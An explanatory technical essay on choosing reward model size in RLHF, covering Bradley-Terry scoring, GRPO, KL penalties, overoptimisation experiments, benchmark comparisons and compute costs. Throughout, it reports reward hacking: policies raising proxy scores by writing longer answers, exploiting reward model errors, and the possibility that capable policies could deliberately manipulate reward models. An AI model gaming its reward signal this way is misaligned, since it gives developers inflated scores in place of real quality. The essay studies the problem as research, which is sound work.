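# Reward model size in RLHF, and when reward shaping and KL penalties are still needed

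## How a reward model steers training, and how its errors get in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of ordinary text, which is different from answering questions well. For most questions, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a second model, called the reward model, to them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that this method assumes that a numerical reward can express what a user wants and that a neural network can approximate this reward.

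The language model being trained is called the policy, and a second model, the reward model, scores its outputs. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. The proxy is the policy's only source of information about quality, so training also pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors. A developer therefore has to decide how large a reward model to use, and what to add to the training method if that model isn't accurate enough.

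### From preference pairs to a score

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the running example here, describes NVIDIA's complete training recipe for policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. About 46,000 came from two open, human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3's annotators grade each pair from −3 to 3, and the team dropped pairs graded 0, where the two answers were about equally good.

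The team also made pairs artificially. A language model rewrote a prompt so that it drifted slightly off topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten prompt. The team then paired this fluent reply to the wrong question with a better answer from a weaker model. Without a method like this, the bad answers would be too easy to tell from the good ones.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion (72B) parameters, and built 7B, 14B and 32B versions for comparison. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models in use range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters.

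To turn choices into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,\,y^+)\,-\,r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the other answer, and $r$ the score. If one answer scores 1 point above the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula is a modelling choice, and Chaudhari and colleagues treat it as one possible account of how a person's hidden aims govern their feedback.

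Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same preference as scores of 1,005 and 1,004, so a score on its own has no meaning. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant, so more data does not remove the ambiguity. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2.

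The scores also have no upper or lower limit. The last layer can output any number, and on a pair with a clear label, widening the gap between the two scores always improves the fit, because the predicted probability reaches 100% only at an infinite gap. The pressure to widen the gap fades as the gap grows, since it is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. But an odd answer can still score far outside the usual range. Wang and colleagues wanted to punish answers that mixed languages but had no minimum score to assign, so they took the lowest score in the batch and subtracted 10.

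### From scores to changes in the policy

The NVIDIA recipe trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (eight in the runs of Wang and colleagues), and the reward model scores every one. GRPO then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

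If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the tokens of the last answer more probable and those of the first two less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant the reward model added to all the scores for that prompt, which is why *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural match for reward models trained on comparisons.

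Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the reward model's errors. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 give exactly the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. If gaps of a few hundredths are within the reward model's error, the policy gets an equally strong update in a direction determined by chance. When a fixed rule computes the rewards, whole groups often tie, and a tied group contributes nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, so the division stretches near-ties instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a proposal to drop the division for a related reason, which is that it favors questions whose rewards vary little. However, dropping it also puts less weight on hard questions where only a few of the answers were right.

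The full objective, in compact form, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote it, and the clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. Wang and colleagues make a single update per batch, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the clipping has no work to do.

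The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy usually taken before reinforcement learning begins. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. The final recipe of Wang and colleagues sets it to 0, which removes the penalty.

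Reward shaping, the other common addition, transforms the reward model's score before the training algorithm uses it, for example by mapping all scores into a fixed range.

### Noise, bias and unfamiliar answers

Noise is error that varies by chance. If a developer trains a reward model twice on the same pairs with different random seeds, the two versions will score some answers slightly differently. Averaging the scores of several such models reduces this noise. If the errors of $k$ models are independent, the variance of their average is $1/k$ of a single model's, so averaging four models halves the typical error.

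Something similar happens within a run that uses only one reward model. The reward model always gives a particular answer the same score, so its error on that answer is fixed, but its errors differ from answer to answer. Each update adds up the effects of eight answers to each of more than a hundred prompts, and errors that don't push training in a common direction largely cancel.

Bias is error that consistently favours some feature, such as length or formatting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer. The reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy can raise its score by writing more without being more informative. Ten reward models trained on the same pairs would probably all share this bias, and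 so would their average. A large batch doesn't help either, because long answers to every prompt get the same undeserved bonus, so every update pushes the policy towards longer answers.

A reward model can also fail on answers unlike those in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution failure. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example of this. Longer answers may always have been better in the training data, and the reward model then keeps favoring length beyond the range in that data, where longer is no longer better. RLHF tends to produce answers unlike the training data because its purpose is to change what the policy writes. A mild preference for length that is harmless among 300-word answers can do serious damage at 3,000 words, so bias and out-of-distribution failure are hard to separate in practice.

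Averaging separately trained reward models helps with unfamiliar answers only to the extent that the models disagree about them. When their scores vary, the mean is steadier than any one model's score, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models make by extrapolating the same wrong rule from the same data.

Wang and colleagues found that when they included prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, RLHF often became unstable or the policy's performance collapsed. They therefore drew their RLHF prompts from the preference dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%. Restricting the prompts doesn't stop the policy's answers from changing throughout the run.

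A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text are not always harmful. The NVIDIA policies can reason at length before answering, and the reward model normally scores only the final answer. If a policy reaches its length limit while still reasoning, the reward model scores the unfinished text instead. It was not trained on such text and typically gives it a low score, which happens to discourage rambling.

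### How much of a gain is real

Gao and colleagues also worked out what noise would do if it were the only error. Let $X$ be the true reward of an answer and $Z$ an independent error, so that the reward model's score is $X+Z$. If both are normally distributed, then among answers whose score lies a given distance above the average, the expected true gain is

$$\text{true gain} = \text{apparent gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

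When the signal and the noise have equal variance, half of the gain in score is real. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because noise contributes as much to a high score as quality does. The real share rises to three quarters if the noise has a third of the signal's variance, and falls to one quarter if it has three times the variance.

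$\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is the variance of true quality among the candidate answers, so the fraction depends on those answers as well as on the reward model. When a policy writes eight answers of nearly equal quality, the same reward model's noise accounts for a larger share of the differences between their scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small they were. The formula describes picking answers by their score, whereas a training run takes hundreds of small steps, so its exact fractions are a rough guide to the results of RLHF.

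The direction of the effect is more certain. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. This kind of noise wastes effort, but it cannot make the true reward fall while the proxy rises.

Gao and colleagues, however, did observe a fall. They trained policies against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using a fixed 6B reward model in place of people. The "gold" reward from the 6B model first rose and then declined. Training past the peak is called overoptimisation. They concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of error was involved, and they expected out-of-distribution failure to be the main cause.

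Rare but very large errors are one way noise can break the assumptions. Most answers with extreme scores would then have them because of such an error, and their expected quality would fall back toward the average. The lack of an upper limit on Bradley-Terry scores can hurt in this case, so this is when limiting their range makes most sense. Limiting the range doesn't correct a consistent bias toward long answers, because the order of the scores stays the same and the longer answer still scores higher.

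### The benchmarks

Researchers can't measure the true reward during a real training run, so they use benchmarks to compare recipes. RewardBench tests the reward model, and the other benchmarks test the policy after training.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | How often the reward model gives the better of two fixed answers the higher score |
| ArenaHard | How a language model acting as judge rates the policy's answers to 500 real user prompts against a baseline model's |
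| ArenaHard with style control | The same, after a statistical correction for answer length and formatting |
| AIME | Accuracy on the 30 problems of a year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy on programming problems from sites such as AtCoder and LeetCode, with unit tests as the check |

The two ArenaHard scores are most useful when compared, because a policy that has improved mainly by writing longer answers does less well after the correction. AIME scores need some caution because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues average over 64 attempts at each problem, which makes the score on those problems more stable but doesn't add new ones.

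### The NVIDIA claim and the choice it bears on

Wang and colleagues claim that training with a smaller reward model needs reward shaping and a KL penalty to stay stable because the model's scores are noisier, while a larger model's scores are accurate and consistent enough to make both unnecessary. They base this on training runs with a 7B and a 72B reward model, with various stabilisers switched on or off.

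In that claim, "noisier" also covers bias in the sense used here, since the same report describes the policy raising its scores under the 7B reward model by writing longer answers. "Unnecessary" refers only to stability. For the successor model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a 235B generative reward model, which writes out a judgement before it gives its scores, and still set a KL coefficient of 0.03 and adjusted the rewards for length. The stated purpose of the penalty was to preserve the policy's abilities in other domains, so the later recipe does not contradict the claim about stability, but it does show that a large reward model is not a sufficient reason to drop the penalty.

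A developer choosing a reward model's size is largely weighing cost against risk. The 8B policy trained for about 800 steps, which required the reward model to score more than 800,000 answers, and a 72B model needs roughly ten times as much computation per answer as a 7B model. The smaller model costs less to run, but the developer has to tune a penalty coefficient and a shaping function, and the run may still collapse. Wang and colleagues advise using such stabilisers only when training shows signs of instability. That is reasonable advice about collapse, but a developer who watches only for instability will miss a policy that learns to pad its answers while training stays stable.

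## Choosing the size of the reward model

A larger reward model might score familiar answers more accurately, and its scores might stay sensible for longer as the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data. The second benefit could matter more in a long training run, because random scoring errors partly cancel over a large batch. Experiments on reward model size mostly support this, but they also show that better preference data can provide much of the same benefit, at least on benchmarks.

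### How size moves the peak

The usual starting point is a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a 6B gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then trained a 1.2B policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty. Because the gold model could score any number of answers, they could track the true reward throughout every run, which would have been very expensive with human judges.

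They measured how far a policy had moved by the KL divergence from its starting point, and worked with the square root of that divergence, $d$. The gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average, followed the same curve for every proxy:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast the true reward grows early on, and $\beta$ how quickly further training reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept this one because it fitted best. This formula cannot be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

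The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero. This happens at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that point $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of $R(d^*) = \beta d^*$. The table shows the results for $\alpha = 1$ and two values of $\beta$. The values are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
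|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 20 | 106 |
| True reward at the peak | 1.79 | 3.09 |
| True reward at $d = 10.3$ | 0.69 | 3.09 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 12.2 | 28.0 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter more than doubles the distance to the peak and raises the peak by 73%, but the formula has a peak for every positive $\beta$.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. If $d$ grows at the same rate for both policies in the table, the one with the lower $\beta$ can train about 2.3 times as long before its true reward starts to fall. A run of fixed length could end before the true reward peaks with one reward model and well after it peaks with another. A developer who saw only those two runs might conclude that the better reward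 model had no overoptimisation problem.

In the experiment, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, while a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to out-of-distribution failure and interpret its decline as growing robustness. Extra noise should lower $\alpha$ instead, because more of the policy's movement would follow the reward model's errors. These runs therefore give little support to the idea that small reward models do worse chiefly because they are noisy. The evidence is less clear-cut for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, because both coefficients changed with size.

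These results don't transfer directly to current reward models. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smallest reward model in the NVIDIA comparison. The proxies also shared the gold model's architecture, and imitating a related model may be easier than imitating people. Gao and colleagues also say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

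### From 7B to 72B

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models of four sizes on the same preference data, all starting from Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Their RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 96.65 | 85.09 | 90.54 | 95.64 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 96.93 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 96.37 | 89.04 | 91.76 | 97.09 |
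| 72B | 95.15 | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |

The 72B model scored 3.17 points higher overall than the 7B model, which means it made about 40% fewer mistakes. Half of the improvement came from the step from 32B to 72B. On Chat Hard, however, where many of the worse answers have subtle flaws meant to mislead the reward model, the 32B model had already made most of the gain.

The starting model also mattered, enough to cancel the benefit of doubling the size. A 14B reward model built on the newer Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 91.72, slightly below the 7B model built on Qwen2.5. The NVIDIA team suspects Qwen3's training had concentrated on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

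The team then ran RLHF with each of the four reward models on one policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier NVIDIA model for mathematics and code. The 72B reward model produced the highest ArenaHard score under style control. With the 7B reward model, the score depended heavily on whether style control was applied, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from style. The training curves support this reading, since the policy raised its reward under the 7B reward model by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable under the 72B reward model.

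The 72B reward model also led to about 3 points higher accuracy on AIME 2025, or roughly one more problem solved out of 30. The NVIDIA team notes that RLHF adds variance, so a difference of this size should be treated with some caution. The effect is also indirect, because the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. One plausible cause is response length. The team credits RLHF with reducing repetition and verbosity, which leaves more of a limited token budget for useful reasoning, and a reward model that favours long answers would reduce this benefit.

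On code benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1 point. In the caption to its chart, the team reports "noticeable degradation" in both code and mathematics with smaller reward models, which is a stronger claim than the figures in the text justify.

It is also unclear whether the 7B run in this comparison used a KL penalty or reward shaping. According to the NVIDIA report, every reward model in the comparison used the plain recipe, which has neither. Yet every 7B run in the report's separate experiments on these stabilisers includes a KL penalty, and the report doesn't explain the difference. If the 7B run in the size comparison had no stabilisers, it may have collapsed early, and its scores may reflect much less training. If it did have them, size was not the only thing that changed. The comparison is good evidence that the 7B reward model encourages padding, but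 weaker evidence about how much of the lost performance comes from the reward model's bad scores and how much from the run ending too soon.

### A smaller gain, and one reversal

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared 9B and 32B reward models on a 9B policy. Both reward models learned from the same data, and about 60% of the study's data was mathematics and code. The reward models learned from right-or-wrong labels on answers for those tasks and from the usual preference pairs for general chat. The team trained policies with GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that typically uses another model to estimate the expected reward.

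The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7 before RLHF.

| Answers sampled per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9B | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points under PPO and 1.6 under GRPO, but with sixteen it added only 0.6 and 0.8. Sampling more answers therefore makes up for part of the difference in size. The gains from training the policy were also much smaller than the gains from using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers, so training doesn't fully transfer a reward model's ability to recognise good answers to the policy.

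However, the 9B reward model had a clear advantage over the 32B model on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general helpfulness from which the team had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted noise in the preference labels.

Style could also explain the result. At NVIDIA, the 7B reward model looked considerably better before the correction for length and formatting than after, and Hou and colleagues describe no such correction for AlignBench. If the benchmark rewards longer answers, a reward model that favors length more strongly would do well on it. Hou and colleagues did not test this, so the result remains an exception to the rule that larger is better, on the type of task for which developers most need a learned reward.

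All of these runs used a KL penalty and normalised rewards within each prompt, and the GRPO runs also shrank negative rewards to keep training stable. The study therefore shows what a larger reward model adds when these measures are in place, but not whether it makes them unnecessary.

### What better data can do instead

A developer can also improve a reward model by giving it more or better comparisons. Size and data turn out to correct different errors.

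Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. This team is at Alibaba and is separate from the NVIDIA one. Users' votes determined which answer in a pair counted as better. The team then tested the reward models on other datasets as training went on:

- **Misleading answers.** On well-written answers that contain an error or miss the question, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
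- **Objective correctness.** On questions in mathematics, code and science, the 1.5B model did not improve on any test. The 7B model improved slightly on some and became worse on harder ones, while the 72B model improved throughout.
- **Subjective preferences.** More data did not help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well until the team corrected for style.

The style results agree with NVIDIA's. Early in training, the Alibaba reward models chose correctly 82% of the time when the better answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. More data improved accuracy when the better answer was shorter, without reducing it when the better answer was longer. The correlation between the models' choices and answer length fell with both model size and data, but stayed higher than in people's choices. The team also generated 256 answers to each benchmark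 prompt and used each reward model to select one. The 72B model's selections were shorter than the 7B model's and did much better on ArenaHard, with or without style control.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models without the StackExchange training on three public preference datasets of very different sizes. The results below are accuracies in per cent after style control.

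| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' preferences | 63.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Correct mathematics | 71.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 69.9 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Correct academic knowledge | 63.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 |
| Detecting misleading answers | 78.9 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 87.9 |

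In this mathematics test, the dataset mattered far more than the size of the model. The 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 6 points higher than the 72B model trained on 100,000. The reverse was true for academic knowledge, where the 72B model with only 7,000 pairs beat the 7B model with 800,000. A plausible reason is that preference labels can train a model to score certain qualities higher but can't easily supply facts the model lacks. The three datasets also differ in source and quality, so the columns don't isolate the effect of quantity.

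Adding the StackExchange training to the 7B model with 7,000 pairs supports the same reading. Its accuracy on misleading answers rose from 78.9% to 86.6%, higher than the 72B model's accuracy without this training, but its accuracy on academic knowledge rose only to 66.5%, below the larger model's 70.2%.

Starting NVIDIA's 72B reward model from the Alibaba checkpoint helped early in training, but the version started from ordinary Qwen2.5 later caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, at 95.15 against 94.08. Millions of forum votes seem to add little when the model is already large and has 82,000 good pairs to learn from.

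In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for prioritizing data over model size. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, selected 26 million of them, and trained reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. But the 1.7B model scored lower on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and its harder successor, RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5), so which model looks better depends on the benchmarks used.

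Larger models still scored higher when the data stayed the same. The average score of the Qwen3 models rose from 70.9 at 0.6B to 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. But an 8B model built on Llama 3.1 reached 85.8, so switching the base model at 8B raised the score more than scaling from 1.7B to 8B within Qwen3.

The results on style are especially relevant to the NVIDIA claim. RM-Bench includes a hard condition in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The earlier 70B model chose correctly in 54.0% of these cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The new 8B models scored 70.1% with Qwen3 and 86.5% with Llama 3.1. Both Wang teams found that larger models tend to resist style better when the data stay fixed, but a large reward model can still have a strong bias if its training data contain one.

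These gains depended on the quality of the pairs as well as their number. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project, the reward model did not improve. Filtering a sample of pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. About 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the earlier 70B model on six benchmarks.

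Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a theory of why more comparisons bring so little. They treat training as a search for the best of many answers whose quality varies according to a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such answers is expected to be about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ better than average, and always choosing it requires a KL divergence of slightly less than $\log n$. The gain therefore grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, $K$. The comparisons set a second limit. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers, so it cannot identify anything better than the best of those. Together the two limits give

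$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Returns from adding comparisons therefore diminish very quickly. Going from NVIDIA's 82,000 comparisons to 820,000 would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 10%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because moving the policy further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

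To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward each proxy could reach followed the predicted curve closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 for noise-free labels. For the 0.6B proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted too similarly to tell apart, but both fitted far better than linear or square-root growth in $M$. The curve kept its shape when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

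The experiment covered choosing and reweighting existing answers, without training a policy. Reward model size can also still matter even though the formula has no term for it, because the theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model generalises from one answer to another, and a better pre-trained model presumably generalises better. In the reported fits, the curve has the same shape for each size of proxy, but this doesn't show how much reward a larger proxy adds.

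Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the true reward unchanged, while a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust in use, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. If that holds more generally, developers can use a larger model or collect more data, whichever costs less.

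The evidence for replacing size with data has one important gap. Most of it comes from scoring fixed answers or choosing among them, while the NVIDIA and Hou comparisons measured policies after RLHF. I would be surprised if

 those gains disappeared entirely during training, but a policy can find errors that a fixed set of test answers doesn't contain.

### When the policy is larger than its reward model

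NVIDIA's 72B reward model was five to ten times the size of the policies it trained. Developers of larger policies often can't afford a reward model that much bigger than the policy, and there is little evidence about what happens when the policy is much larger than the reward model.

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against a 12M-parameter reward model. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the weak reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less, having started from a higher reward. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

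Hou and colleagues found the same decline in benefit at a much larger scale. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. They suspect that inaccurate rewards limit the larger policies' gains. However, the gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model, so the reward model's relative size can't fully explain the decline. A stronger policy may have less to learn from this kind of training.

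Neither study suggests that a reward model must be as large as the policy to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues caution, however, that the policies they tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can. Current policies are far more capable than those.

### The cost of scoring

Scoring answers with a 72B reward model takes ten times as much computation as with a 7B one, but scoring is only part of training. Generating the answers and updating the policy on them take most of the computation when the policy reasons at length.

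The table gives a rough estimate of the accelerator-hours for two assumed lengths of the policy's full output. Processing one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. NVIDIA's 8B policy generated about 819,000 answers during training. The estimate assumes that the reward model processes 1,000 tokens per answer, since its input normally excludes the reasoning, and that each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

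| | 7B reward model | 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 8 | 82 |
| Whole run, policy writes 6,000 tokens per answer | 226 | 300 |
| Whole run, policy writes 1,000 tokens per answer | 44 | 118 |

The larger reward model adds about a third to the compute for the reasoning policy's run and multiplies the compute by 2.7 for the policy that answers directly. Generating text usually uses an accelerator less efficiently than processing existing text, so the actual increase in accelerator time is probably smaller in both cases.

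Memory also limits the choice of model size. At 16 bits per parameter, a 72B model takes up 144 gigabytes, so a developer with 80-gigabyte accelerators has to split it across several of them. A 7B model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one. Training the reward model also takes compute, but only once. On the same assumptions, one pass over 82,000 pairs takes about 49 accelerator-hours for the 72B model and 5 for the 7B model.

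A larger reward model can still improve a policy with less computation than sampling more answers. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the 32B reward model with four answers per prompt beat the 9B model with sixteen by half a point, under both PPO and GRPO. By the same rule of thumb, the 32B setup needed little more than a third of the computation, because the policy generated and learned from only a quarter as many answers.

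Failed runs can also change which reward model requires less compute. If a run with the 7B reward model collapses near the end and the developer has to repeat it, training the reasoning policy in the table takes 452 accelerator-hours instead of 226, compared with 300 for a single run with the 72B model. For the policy that answers directly, the 7B model still requires less compute after one failed run, but not after two.

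## Testing a reward model before and during training

A failed RLHF run can waste hundreds of accelerator-hours, while most tests of a reward model take very little compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) reports that testing a 70B reward model on its benchmark took about half an hour, whereas each training run took two days on 16 accelerators. Such quick tests can rule out a bad reward model, but they can't guarantee that a good one will stay reliable through a whole run, so developers also have to measure during training.

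### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A sensible first test is accuracy on preference pairs outside the reward model's training data. Guessing gets half of these pairs right, so a score near 50% usually means the setup has a mistake. When Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built a 14B reward model on Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on, it scored 46.4% on RewardBench and 29.1% on the Chat part. With the mode off, it scored 91.7%.

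Among reward models that work properly, accuracy is much less informative. The NVIDIA team found that low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring reward model didn't always produce the best policy. They suspect that differences above 90% matter little, and that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse performance after RLHF.

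RewardBench 2 is an attempt to fix this with harder questions. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users and not previously published. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it selects answers. They had one policy generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and took the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

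The link to training was much weaker. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models on a policy from Tulu 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
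|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu base, deliberately bad | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu base, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct base | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Between about 50 and 69 points, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The highest-scoring reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench. They conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that a developer should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

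The advice about lineage may not hold everywhere. NVIDIA built its 72B reward model on Qwen2.5-Instruct and its policies on Qwen3 base models. That mismatch is at least as large, yet RLHF still raised one 8B policy's ArenaHard score from 71.7 to 89.9. NVIDIA's reward model was nine times the size of the mismatched ones in the PPO experiment. The larger size might help, but neither team tested this.

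The flat part of the results may also depend on the KL penalty used in all 17 PPO runs. The penalty kept the policies closer to their starting point, and differences between reward models could matter more when nothing limits how far the policy moves, as in NVIDIA's final recipe.

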